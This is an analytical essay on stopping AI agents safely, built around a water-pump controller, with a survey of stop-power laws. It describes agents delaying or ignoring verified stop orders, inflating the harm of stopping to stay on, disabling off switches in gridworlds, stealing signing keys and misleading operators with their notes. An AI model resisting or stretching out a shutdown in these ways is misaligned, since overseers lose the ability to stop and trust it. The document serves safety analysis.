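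The protection from signing stop orders also depends on someone checking the signature. In the signed tests on Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6-Sol checked only about 7% of requests, yet it stopped 99.7% of the time. An agent that stops without checking the signature would presumably stop for a forgery too. It would be safer to have an ordinary program check every stop order and, if it's genuine, cut the agent's access to the pumps. That would also stop agents that give garbled replies or that verify an order and carry on anyway. On SWE-chat, 61% of non-compliant replies came after a successful check, and in many of them the agent asked for more time.

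A signature shows at most who sent an order. An authorised engineer can misread a gauge and sign a mistaken order, and an attacker who steals the key can sign any order. The order that took Fable 5 offline was genuine, but a signature could not have shown whether it was justified.

Requiring signatures can cause missed stops. If the computer that signs orders breaks down, or the person who notices the danger is a firefighter with no key, a genuine order will fail the check. One compromise, based on the threshold, is for the operator to accept unsigned orders when the tank is full and the crew is on site, because a wrongful stop then does little harm, and to require a signature or a phone call when the tank is low. A stop switch on the wall of the pumping station also helps, because an attacker can't press it remotely.

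### When the agent wants to stop

No researcher has tested how a shutdown-seeking agent would respond to a forged shutdown order, but its goal gives it a reason to obey and no reason to check that the order is real. It might even look for forged orders, or write one into a log that it will read later. A system outside the agent would therefore have to verify orders. If orders were verified by a signing key, an agent that could steal the key would do so, because it could then sign its own shutdown order.

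A shutdown-seeking agent should at least be less likely to keep running after a genuine order to stop. The remaining danger is that it acquires a harmful ability that doesn't help it reach the shutdown button.

Wrongful stops are harder to limit because the agent does not weigh C against H. It stops as soon as it can, however badly that affects the town, even if it escaped only because someone left a password in a file.

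The threshold shows how many accidental stops an operator can tolerate. Suppose a shutdown-seeking agent has one chance in 1,000 each year of becoming dangerous, and shuts itself down in time if it does. With H at \$2 billion, the shutdown goal is worth \$2 million a year. If a stop costs \$20 million, one accidental stop every ten years cancels out the benefit. If a fallback cuts the cost to \$500,000, the operator can tolerate about four a year. The case for giving an agent this goal therefore depends heavily on what happens when the agent shuts down.

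### A way out that takes years to find

Conitzer thinks that if an agent can reach its shutdown button only through something that inherently takes a long time, people might come to depend on the agent before it gets there.

Suppose the shutdown button is behind a lock with a million possible codes, and the agent can try one a minute while it runs the pumps. Trying them all would take about 694 days. The agent could work well for nearly two years, long enough for the crew to get badly out of practice, and then shut itself down. This would be a wrongful stop, because the agent need not have become any more capable in the meantime.

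Conitzer's remedy is to use puzzles where "either you get it right away or you never will". For example, the designers could replace the code with one that only a capable hacker could work out, and allow three guesses. An agent with that skill would leave on its first day, during testing, while one without it would have a three-in-a-million chance of guessing the code.

The remedy deals with slow searches, but an agent can also gain a new ability late. If the operator connects it to better software in its third year, it may become able to solve a puzzle it couldn't solve before. The tripwire would be working as intended, but the town would lose its controller after years of dependence. The designers could avoid that by closing the exits for good after testing, but then the agent would have no tripwire in service. It might be better to treat every upgrade like the agent's first day in service,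 installing it with the tank full and the crew at the pumps.

Changes outside the agent can also make it able to shut down. Conitzer worries that a publicised discovery could let older models shut down too. This is plausible if the discovery is, for example, a flaw in the software that keeps the agent contained, because using a published flaw is much easier than finding one.

After the Fable 5 order, Anthropic found that every older and weaker model it tested, including Haiku 4.5, could also write the exploit that helped to get its newest public model withdrawn. If those models had sought shutdown, and writing the exploit had given them access to a shutdown button, none would have been a dependable replacement. An operator would need a fallback without a shutdown goal, such as a simple automatic controller or a human crew.

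### One discovery, many stops

Conitzer doesn't discuss many operators running shutdown-seeking agents on the same model, but his example seems to imply that the agents could all stop together. They would have the same goal and similar abilities, and if they could read the news, they would learn of the same discovery at about the same time.

Suppose 100 operators each have a 1% chance a year of losing their agent in this way. If the agents find ways to shut down independently, about one stops each year on average, and a shared emergency team can probably cope. If they all depend on the same discovery, the average is still one a year, but all 100 stop on the same day about once a century. An operator couldn't distinguish these two cases by looking only at its own record.

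Giving each operator's agent a different exit would help against some discoveries, such as a leaked password, which would then release only one agent. Different exits would help less against a new technique, such as a general way to break the type of lock that all the agents use.

Simultaneous stops also change how much evidence a stop needs. Take the five towns that share one practised crew, and suppose a stop costs \$500,000 in each town that the crew reaches in time and \$20 million in each town that it doesn't. If all five agents stop together, the crew reaches three towns in time, so the total is

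3 × \$0.5 million + 2 × \$20 million = \$41.5 million.

If a dangerous model would do \$2 billion of harm in each town, the threshold is \$41.5 million ÷ \$10 billion, or about 0.4%. For one town on its own, it would be 0.025%. Because the towns share a crew, they need about 17 times as much evidence to justify stopping the model everywhere.

People ordering the stop could avoid this by switching the agents off one at a time, two hours apart, so the crew could reach every town before its tank ran low. The last agent would keep running for eight hours after the first had stopped, which might be too long if the danger was urgent. Shutdown-seeking agents that had all just learned of the same way to shut themselves down would have no reason to wait for the crew.

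## Whether a duty to stop gracefully gives an agent a reason to delay

Requiring an agent to hand over its work before it stops would make shutdowns less abrupt. But a handover takes time, and an agent that must avoid causing harm by stopping has a reason to keep running until the handover is complete. If the agent also decides when the handover is complete, it has some control over when it obeys the operator's order to stop.

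### How long a careful agent would wait

An invented model makes the conflict easier to see. An agent receives a stop order and can spend *t* minutes on a handover before it stops. The harm from stopping is then

h × e^(−t/10),

where *h* is the harm from stopping at once. Ten minutes of handover cut the harm to about 37% of *h*, and twenty minutes cut it to about 14%. Each minute of delay also costs 1, so the total cost is h × e^(−t/10) + t.

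Waiting pays as long as another minute removes more than 1 unit of harm. After *t* minutes the harm is falling by (h/10) × e^(−t/10) a minute. Setting this equal to 1 gives the best delay:

t = 10 × ln(h/10).

This applies when *h* is more than 10. When *h* is 10 or less, even the first minute of delay does more harm than it prevents, so the agent should stop at once.

| Harm from stopping at once (h) | Best delay | Total cost with the best delay |
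|---|---|---|
| 10 | None | 10 |
| 100 | 23 minutes | 33 |
| 1,000 | 46 minutes | 56 |

If the agent has the right numbers, the town should want it to wait this long. But the cost of a minute's delay depends on why somebody wants the agent to stop, and the agent may not know the reason. Suppose an engineer has discovered that attackers tampered with the agent, so each minute of delay costs 20. With *h* at 100, the engineer wants an immediate stop, which costs 100. An agent that still thinks a minute costs 1 waits 23 minutes, and the total cost is about 470.

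The formula also assumes that the handover is making progress. If the crew is stuck in traffic, *h* may still be 100 after 23 minutes. An agent that expects the crew at any moment will then calculate that it should wait another 23 minutes. It could keep postponing its shutdown all night without ever deciding to disobey.

Slower handovers justify much longer delays. If harm takes 120 minutes rather than 10 to fall to 37% of its initial level, the best delay for *h* = 1,000 is 120 × ln(1,000/120), or more than four hours.

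An agent whose objective included only the model's two costs would do better with a smaller *h*. But an agent whose objective also included finishing its work would gain from a larger *h*, because the extra harm would justify staying on. It might replace a simple pumping schedule with one that nobody else understands. If that raised *h* from 100 to 1,000, the agent could justify running for another 23 minutes. Carey and Everitt added their caution condition to close this loophole. The operator can also remove the reason to wait, however the agent's objective treats shutdown, by adding a standby controller that cuts *h* from 1,000 to 10.

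### Stopping quickly and gracefully

Conitzer wants a shutdown-seeking agent to stop quickly and "gracefully", by which he means without influencing the world much. He worries about what an agent would do if it could shut itself down but delayed. It might make major changes in the world to ensure that its shutdown plan worked, or prepare backup plans in case the plan failed. So an agent can delay even though shutdown is its main goal.

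He suggests putting the shutdown button within easy reach and telling the agent that breaking out of the outer sandbox is the wrong way to stop. He also hopes that research on limiting an agent's effects will help designers specify that the agent should "just press the button and do nothing else".

Pressing the shutdown button and doing nothing else would be both quick and graceful during testing, but in a water network it is a sudden stop. A handover requires the agent to influence the world by calling the crew, filling the tank and setting the pumps to a steady rate. Designers of a pump controller would have to decide how much to delay shutdown for a better handover, and Conitzer's definition of grace doesn't help them decide.

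### Why "do nothing" is a poor standard

Research on side effects has run into a related problem, which is that "doing nothing" can be a misleading standard of harmlessness. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, studied agents that receive, at each step,

task reward − β × deviation from a baseline.

The baseline is a state of the world that designers choose for comparison, and β sets how heavily deviations from it count. One measure of deviation is the average reduction in how easily the agent can reach each possible state. Suppose there are ten states, the agent could reach nine of them from the baseline, and its action leaves only six of those nine reachable. If a state counts as 1 when it is reachable and 0 when it isn't, the deviation is (9 − 6)/10 = 0.3.

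The simplest baseline is the agent's starting state. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' gridworlds, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so agents with this baseline took the dish off the belt, even though the sushi had nothing to do with their task. A pump controller that started work with a full tank would similarly have a reason to keep people from using the water.

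Another baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. Krakovna and colleagues define doing nothing as equivalent to being switched off for that step. They tested this baseline by rewarding an agent for taking a vase off a belt before it reached the end and broke. With several of the penalties, the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break, as it would have in the baseline. In the example town, the tank would have run dry long ago if the controller had never done anything, so after earning its reward for filling the tank, the controller would have a reason to let it drain.

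To avoid this, Krakovna and colleagues use a *stepwise inaction* baseline, which compares the agent's latest action with doing nothing at that step. The agent receives a penalty once, when it makes a change, and gains nothing by undoing the change later. To catch delayed effects, they also compare how the two situations would develop if the agent did nothing from then on. Combined with a measure that accounts for the size of the damage, this baseline avoided the bad behaviour in their sushi and vase tests.

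But even this baseline fails when doing nothing is dangerous. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any point would cause a crash. The agent therefore receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway.

A pump controller is in this position all the time. If the tank is at 3 m and the controller does nothing for an hour, the level falls to 2.5 m. If it deliberately leaves the pumps off for that hour to save electricity, the level also falls to 2.5 m, so there is no penalty. There is also never a penalty for a sudden stop, even when the tank is nearly empty, because stopping is the baseline.

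Krakovna and colleagues suggest a better baseline for the car, such as following the road, but say that it is hard to define one that works for every task. Defining one for an operator's single task is easier. For the town, the baseline could be the crew running the pumps. If the agent stops suddenly when the level is 2.5 m and the practised crew takes two hours to gain control, the level falls to 1.5 m. It would have stayed at 2.5 m if the crew had already been in charge, so the stop now counts as a deviation of 1 m. This baseline measures the harm properly but brings back the reason to delay, because the agent can avoid the penalty by running until the crew arrives.

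Side-effect penalties can even encourage an agent to resist shutdown. In another test, the agent could disable an off switch that would otherwise end its run before it reached its goal. Krakovna and colleagues compared penalties for losing options with penalties for any change in the options available. When the agent's options were measured against those it would have had if it had done nothing from the start, agents penalized only for losing options disabled the switch, probably because staying on gave them more options and the penalty didn't count gains. Agents penalized for any change left the switch alone, but Krakovna and colleagues note that such a penalty also discourages desirable changes.

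A good handover consists largely of desirable changes, such as getting a crew into position. The side-effect penalty that leaves the agent free to make these changes also led agents in a small gridworld to disable the shutdown switch. That result may not carry over to real controllers, but it is a reason to test an agent's response to shutdown again after adding a side-effect penalty.

### Plans that can be abandoned halfway

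Stopping an agent doesn't necessarily stop the processes it has started. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Abortable plans*, imagines telling an AI to paint a car pink. The AI builds tiny self-copying machines to do the painting. If somebody presses its shutdown button, the AI stops acting, but the machines may keep copying themselves and painting.

Yudkowsky calls a plan *abortable* if people can readily stop it in a way that leaves very little net effect on the world. An AI with an abort button would build its machines so that they and any copies quietly destroyed themselves when told to abort. This should take as little further action by the AI as possible. The AI has to plan for an abort from the beginning, so that the unfinished work and the abort procedure together have little effect.

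Suppose the pump controller has to close six valves to isolate a stretch of pipe for cleaning. If it stops after the fourth, it may leave a street without water. To make the plan abortable, the controller could give each valve a local timer that reopens it after ten minutes unless the controller renews the command. The valves would then reopen after a stop order or a crash, and the controller would have no reason to ask for time to finish.

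An abort instruction works well for jobs with a beginning and an end. It works less well for pumping, because stopping the pumps causes the harm, and the instruction can't refill a tank or restore a crew's lost skills. Some one-off jobs are also hard to reverse quickly. If the agent has drained the tank for an inspection, refilling it may take hours, so the agent should start such a job only when a fallback is ready to finish it.

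In Yudkowsky's example, the AI designs the abort procedure. If an operator stops an agent because its plans have become untrustworthy, its plan for aborting them may be untrustworthy too. Simple timers that engineers have fitted and checked would be safer.

### Taking the timing away from the agent

A deadline is the simplest remedy. The operator allows a fixed time for winding down after a stop order, and then an ordinary program cuts off the agent's access to the pumps. This limits how long a stalled handover can last, and the agent can't negotiate an extension.

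The deadline limits the delay but not the harm. In the model, a deadline of ten minutes with *h* = 100 leaves harm of about 37. Adding the ten minutes of delay gives a total of 47, compared with 100 for stopping at once and 33 for the best delay. With *h* = 1,000, the total is 378, compared with 56 for the best delay. A short deadline gives the least protection to the town that depends most on the agent. That town's operator will be the most tempted to extend the deadline, and an agent that had made itself necessary might count on the extension.

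An attacker who controls the agent could do a lot of damage in ten minutes, so the operator also needs to be able to order a category 0 stop, which cuts off the agent's access immediately. The operator should choose which stop to order, since a compromised agent would choose the slow one.

Another remedy is for the agent to prepare the handover continuously, before anyone orders it to stop. It would keep an up-to-date list of its unfinished commands, leave the pumps on settings that are safe without it, and keep enough water in the tank for the crew to take over. If this holds *h* at 10 instead of 1,000, the harm from an ordered stop falls from 56 to 10. The harm from a crash falls from 1,000 to 10, because a crashed agent can't wind down. Preparation therefore matters most for stops that a deadline can't help with, such as a provider's sudden withdrawal of a model.

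The town has to pay for preparation every day. With one ordered stop a month, preparation saves about 46 a month, so it is worth at most 1.5 a day. With one crash a month, it saves 990 a month, so it is worth up to 33 a day. If the town judged preparation only by its results in ordered stops, it would spend far too little on it.

Continuous preparation also relies on the agent's account of what it is doing. If the agent is wrong about which valves are open, its notes will mislead the crew, and a deceptive agent could mislead them on purpose. The crew therefore still needs drills, and should practise checking the notes against the equipment.

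The third remedy is to have a separate system run the wind-down. When the operator orders a stop, the agent immediately loses access to the pumps, and a simpler program holds them at a steady rate, calls the crew and reopens any valves that are safe to reopen. This applies the idea behind the Simplex architecture to shutdown orders. The agent has no part in the handover, so it can't use the handover as a reason to keep control.

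The wind-down program can detect that a valve is closed, but it may be unable to determine why. For example, the agent may have just closed the valve to isolate a burst pipe. A program simple enough for engineers to verify will handle only the situations they foresaw. A second AI agent would be more flexible, but the operator would then have to decide when that agent should stop.

The separate program would also have to keep the tank full for at least two hours before it stopped, because the unpractised crew needs eight hours and a full tank supplies the town for only six.

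The remedies work better together. The separate program can use the agent's notes to find out why a valve is closed, and a deadline can limit how long the agent answers the crew's questions. The agent no longer controls anything during that time, so a longer deadline is less dangerous, although a manipulative agent could still give the crew bad advice.

### What developers tell their models

The rules that AI companies write for their models' behavior affect whether an agent treats unfinished work as a reason to keep working. OpenAI published a new version of its rules, the Model Spec, on October 29, 2026. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article on the German AI site KIberblick, reports that a new section on human oversight requires models to remain correctable, make errors and risks visible, and not get around monitoring, correction or shutdown.

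OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. These aims could conflict if an agent is ordered to stop in the middle of a handover. An agent that asks for five more minutes to brief the crew is using its judgement and isn't obviously evading shutdown, but it probably is evading shutdown if it keeps working for those five minutes without permission.

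An earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, from October 2025, contains detailed rules for agents. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, compared it with the newer one and found them "philosophically and practically similar" (*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, 2026). The earlier rules are therefore probably still a fair guide to OpenAI's approach, though the details may have changed.

The 2025 version requires an agent and its user to agree on what the agent may do. Every agreement must include a shutdown timer, after which the agent stops acting until somebody confirms a new agreement. An agent that delegates work must also make sure the agents under it respect requests to stop. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* date these limits on an agent's autonomy to September 2025 and compare them to a consultant's agreement with a client.

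The timer acts as an outside deadline if the platform enforces it, but it limits the whole run rather than the wind-down after a stop order. It could also cause a sudden stop. If a pump controller's timer ran out at night and nobody had confirmed a new agreement, the controller would stop pumping while everyone was asleep. An operator could avoid this by setting the timer to run out when the crew is on site.

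Under the same version, models should also prepare for an abrupt shutdown, whether from a crash or a stop request, before they take irreversible steps. They might save the current state, try a dry run, or record what they have done and how to reverse it. This resembles continuous preparation and Yudkowsky's abortable plans. A model that follows this rule prepares before it is ordered to stop, so it needs less time afterwards.

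A more ambiguous clause from OpenAI forbids models to pursue self-preservation or evade shutdown as ends in themselves, but allows them to consider such things when "strictly instrumental" to following their instructions. A standing instruction never to let the tank fall below 2 m could seem to make a delay instrumental. If the same person later orders a stop, the later instruction takes priority. But the 2025 version also ranks instructions from the company that built an application above those from its users. If that company set the tank rule and the night operator ordered the stop as an ordinary user, a model might conclude that the tank rule came first. The operator can prevent this by having the application state that stop orders override all other instructions about the pumps.

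The 2025 version makes inaction the model's default when two of its highest-ranking rules conflict. That is sensible for a chatbot, which rarely hurts anyone by not replying. For a pump controller, inaction can cause harm, as it does with the baseline in Krakovna and colleagues' car example. The default does mean that the model should stop rather than delay, so the operator has to make sure that stopping is safe.

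*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail Anthropic's intentions for its Claude models. Anthropic uses the document in training and, according to the document, its content directly shapes how Claude behaves. If written principles have that effect, their wording can create or remove a reason to delay. For example, a model that learned never to leave work half-finished might treat every interrupted task as a reason to carry on. Under a safer principle, the model would prepare for interruption before starting a task, and would stop when told to even if the preparation had failed.

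Written rules can't guarantee when an agent will stop, however. As KIberblick points out, OpenAI acknowledges that its deployed models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec, and some models in the ShutdownMod tests asked for more time even after verifying a stop order. An operator who needs an agent to stop by a particular minute has to be able to cut off its access.

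## What laws and official guidance say about stopping safely

The operator of a town's water supply can choose to shut off its own AI agent when the tank is full. The provider can also stop the agent by withdrawing its model, and a government can order the provider to do so, but neither is likely to know how much water the town has left. A law could make any of the three responsible for stopping the agent safely. It could require that the AI can be stopped, that the service continues afterwards, or both. So far, lawmakers have concentrated on making sure the AI can be stopped.

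### The EU's stop button

The main safety duties in the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists these, including AI systems used as safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

It's unclear whether this entry covers an agent that runs a town's pumps. One of the Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, describes these safety components as systems that protect people or equipment but aren't needed for the service to function, such as water pressure monitors. A town's water service does need its pump agent to function. But the Act's general definition, as adopted in 2024, includes components whose failure endangers health or safety, which fits the agent well. The European Commission's guidelines on which systems are high-risk were still a draft in July 2026, according to Paul, Weiss'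 *Next stop on the digital omnibus*.

Article 14(4)(e) requires the provider of a high-risk agent to build in a stop button or something similar, so that the person overseeing the agent can make it "come to a halt in a safe state". Perez points out that the Act doesn't define a safe state. The phrase refers to the AI system, so an agent that completes its last command, saves its records and stops has arguably halted in a safe state, even if homes lose water six hours later.

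Article 15 comes closer to requiring continuity. It allows providers to make a system robust through redundancy, which may include backup or fail-safe plans, but requires neither. A second copy of the agent would count as redundancy, although it could fail for the same reason as the first.

Article 26(5) of the EU AI Act applies to the "deployer", the organisation that uses the system. If a water company has reason to think that using the agent as instructed may present a risk, it must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend use of the agent. The article has no exception for cases where suspension would itself do harm. Taken literally, it could require a town to cut off its own water if its crew is unpractised at running the plant by hand.

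The duties can also move from one company to another. A water company that uses a general-purpose assistant to run pumps may become the provider of a high-risk system. The assistant's supplier must then give the water company information and technical access, but mainly to help show that the system complies with the Act. Perez concludes that responsibility can end up with the party less able to stop the system.

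Public authorities do not control an AI system's stop button, but national regulators can make a company fix, withdraw or recall a risky system, and may give the company up to 15 working days to do so. The European Commission can require a provider to withdraw a general-purpose model, which could stop many operators' agents at once.

The high-risk duties do not yet apply to infrastructure. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed the start date for Annex III systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. Until then, a European water company would not breach these articles by running its pumps with an agent that has no stop button.

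### Two American bills aimed at developers

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) would have applied to developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over \$100 million to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown" of the training run, the model, and every copy or variant under its control.

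The bill also required a developer carrying out a full shutdown to take into account, "as appropriate", the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. This left the developer to judge that risk. The clause didn't require the developer to find out who relied on the model, warn them or give them time to prepare. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would give the government the power to order AI systems stopped. Perez finds no such power in any existing American AI law. The bill would bind companies that offer an AI system to others, earned at least \$500 million from it in the previous year, and used more than \$100 million of computing power to develop it. It would place no duties on a water company that only used the system.

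The Department of Homeland Security would require those companies to stay able to stop a model from producing output, cut off its users, suspend one account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. After a "covered incident", the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to take proportionate action, from slowing the system to shutting it down. Covered incidents include an AI system interfering with a shutdown order, hiding its actions from a monitor, or unintentionally causing ten deaths or \$100 million of damage.

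Covered incidents also include loss of control, in which a system pursues a goal its developer or operator didn't intend, for example by ignoring instructions in critical infrastructure. If one town's pump agent did this, the Secretary could in principle order the provider to shut the model down for every town, though suspending one account would probably be the proportionate response. A shutdown-seeking agent that switched itself off would be pursuing the goal its developer gave it, so this probably wouldn't count as loss of control. An order to shut it down wouldn't help either, because it would already be off.

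The bill gives dependent services some protection, but mostly when the department writes its rules, which is the wrong stage. At that point the department would have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, and measures such as moving a dependent operation to a backup or an earlier model. The part on emergency orders mentions neither. An order has to be proportionate to the incident, but the bill doesn't require anyone to weigh the harm the stop would do. The company must then notify operators and users as soon as practicable, and "to the extent practicable", so an operator might hear about the stop only after its agent had stopped working.

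An appeal would come too late for the town. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary has five days to answer. The order stays in force during that time. An answer could take a week, but a full tank lasts six hours. Only the company that received the order can use this procedure. As Perez notes, the bill also sets no time limit on an order and no conditions for restarting.

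Fines could reach \$2 million a day for breaking the rules and \$20 million a day for breaching the emergency provisions. These fines would give a provider a strong reason to obey before raising objections, even if it feared that obeying would cut off a town's water.

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Its main sponsor, Ted Lieu, wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in early January. House Democrats elected Lieu their caucus chair on November 18, which should help the bill if it has to start again in the new Congress.

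### What Montana took out

The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), as Senator Daniel Zolnikov introduced it, would have required anyone using AI to control critical infrastructure to be able to disable the AI's control and return to human control "within a reasonable amount of time", and to consider the disruption a shutdown might cause. They would also have had to have a fallback, review their plan every year and test it, so that they could keep the facility running without the AI.

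In the example town, a test would have shown that the unpractised crew couldn't take over in time. The operator would then have had to train the crew or find another fallback.

The version that became law has none of this. *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (Montana Code Annotated 2025, section 2-10-205) requires the operator to develop a "reasonable" risk management policy after deploying the system. The policy must consider a recognised framework, such as one from the US standards institute NIST or "ISO/IEC 4200", presumably a slip for ISO/IEC 42001. A plan written under federal requirements also counts. An operator could therefore comply by writing a good policy, without ever rehearsing a takeover.

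The law also covers fewer systems than the original bill. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025) explains that it applies to 22 kinds of facility, including power plants and water systems, but only where AI makes or substantially shapes a "consequential decision", a term the law doesn't define. The final text from the Montana Legislature exempts narrow procedural tasks. It also exempts technology that communicates in natural language to inform users or generate content, if a policy forbids unlawful content. An operator might try to claim that exemption for a language-model agent, though an agent that runs pumps does much more than give information.

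The Montana act mainly protects a right to own and use computers, so any state or local restriction needs a compelling reason. The original bill listed the ability to shut down infrastructure AI and return to human control as one such reason. The final act lists having a risk management policy instead. A Montana city could still argue that a fallback requirement meets the standard, but the removed shutdown wording would have been its best argument.

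### Advice for operators

The US agency CISA and its partners, security agencies from seven countries in all, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* on December 3, 2025. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps. The agencies only "encourage" infrastructure operators to follow the advice, which includes managing risks to the availability and reliability of their services, such as a model becoming less accurate over time or an AI system bypassing a safety process. According to a summary by NCSC New Zealand, one of the partner agencies, the advice also includes setting up oversight, continuously testing AI models, and adding AI to incident response plans.

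Under item MANAGE 2.4 of NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (2023), an organisation has mechanisms "in place and applied" to override, disengage or deactivate an AI system. A Montana operator that chooses this framework has to consider that item but doesn't have to adopt it.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Ability to stop | Continuity of service | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
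| EU AI Act | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Required | Backup plans optional | Infrastructure duties start December 2, 2027 |
| SB 1047 | Developers of very large models | Required | Developer considers disruption | Vetoed in 2024 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Large providers | Required | Government considers backups when writing rules | In committee |
| Montana bill as introduced | Operators | Required | Tested fallback required | Amended before passage |
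| Montana section 2-10-205 | Operators | Not required | Not required | In force since April 2025 |
| CISA guidance | Nobody | Oversight advised | Managing risks to availability advised | Published in 2025 |
| NIST MANAGE 2.4 | Nobody | Advised | Not covered | Published in 2023 |

### Forty instruments and seven binding duties

Perez surveyed forty AI laws, standards and company policies from around the world and found binding stopping requirements in seven: the EU AI Act, a California law on labelling AI content, two instruments from China, two from South Korea and one from Vietnam. Most of these require stopping a service, a use or a flow of information. Only the EU law, the Vietnamese law and the older South Korean law provide for stopping an AI system while it runs.

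The South Korean law lets the head of any central government agency request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The recipient must comply unless it has "good cause" not to, and a hospital or water company could presumably argue that it has good cause if stopping the system would be dangerous. In Vietnam, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, and government agencies can require a suspension. The safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI do not provide for halting a model that is already running.

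The survey leaves out laws on older activities that now use AI, such as vehicle codes, so it could miss a duty in a country's water or electricity law. Perez separately checked North American continuity rules for health records, power companies and banks. These rules require plans for emergencies and recovery, but they don't require that the service can run without AI. They may still help, because a crew that can run the pumps after a cyberattack can probably run them after the agent stops. Other countries' continuity rules may require more.

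### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez also studied what happens when an AI system does harm, using the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, each independently classified 1,400 incidents. Perez resolved differences between the classifications by hand or by rules fixed in advance, and excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm.

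Nothing stopped the system in 972 of the remaining 1,213 incidents (80%). A technical cut-off inside the system stopped it in only 32 of the other 241, and companies, regulators, courts and infrastructure providers stopped it in the rest.

In 632 of the 972 incidents without a stop, Perez judged that a stop was possible but that something needed for it was missing. In 506 of those 632, the missing element was legal authority rather than technology. But the pattern reversed in the cases most like a pump controller. Legal authority was the missing element in only 20% of the cases with physical harm and 14% of those involving agentic systems, such as driverless cars and robots. A government power to order a stop would do little for these systems unless someone were also required to build a way to carry it out.

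That reversal is based on only 35 agentic cases, and the classifications are uncertain. The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in 80% of incidents, but agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only 60%. Perez rechecked 24 mostly difficult cases on which the models had agreed and found that five needed correcting. A rule that treated deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps also raised the overall legal share.

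The 80% figure is a share of reported incidents, so it leaves out most cases where somebody quietly stopped a system before it did harm. It also includes harms that were over in seconds, such as a fatal Tesla crash in 2016. For both reasons, it doesn't measure the chance that a stop order will fail. The study also doesn't estimate how much damage stopping these systems would have caused, so it provides evidence about missed stops but little about wrongful ones.

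### The dispute over government stop powers

Supporters of the AI Kill Switch Act argue that nobody should deploy a powerful AI system without a reliable way to turn it off, and that no law currently guarantees one. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. Fewer might support using it if their own water depended on the system.

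The withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026 provides a better argument for strong stop powers. Lieu's office complains that the government "had to awkwardly use an export law" to stop the models. Because that order depended on nationality, which Anthropic couldn't check, everybody lost access. A law written for the purpose could let the government suspend only the dangerous accounts or uses, which could protect continuity better than improvised powers do.

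It is less clear whether the bill would achieve this. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) points out that the government would still rely on companies' cooperation, and that future models might get around a kill switch. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing, so it probably would not have covered the escape of OpenAI's agents in July, which its sponsors cite as a reason for the bill.

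The case against such powers is that they make it easy to stop a service from a distance. An official in Washington can have evidence that a model is dangerous without knowing which towns have low tanks or untrained crews, and may have no time to find out if the model must be contained quickly. A standing channel for stop orders would also attract attackers, and Perez warns that a system obeying anyone who plausibly asks "can be commandeered as easily as halted".

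When Anthropic objected to the June order, it still accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a legal process "grounded in technical facts". Such a process would help prevent mistaken orders, but it wouldn't help a town that lost its water because of a correct order.

Perez would allow emergency orders but limit them. Each order would have to identify the activity to stop, give reasons, limit disruption to other users, set conditions for restarting, and expire after a short time unless renewed. Hospitals, banks and utilities would have to maintain a minimum service, and the agency giving the orders would need its own plan for working without the systems it might stop.

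This division of responsibility seems better than the one in any law now in force. The provider can keep the switch working and warn its customers, and the state can require both and check compliance, but only the operator can have a crew ready at the pumps. The operator's duty is also the only one that helps when the agent crashes or shuts itself down without an order.

The operator would have to pay for that crew every year, even if a stop never happened. A small water company might decide an agent wasn't worth the expense and keep running its pumps without one.
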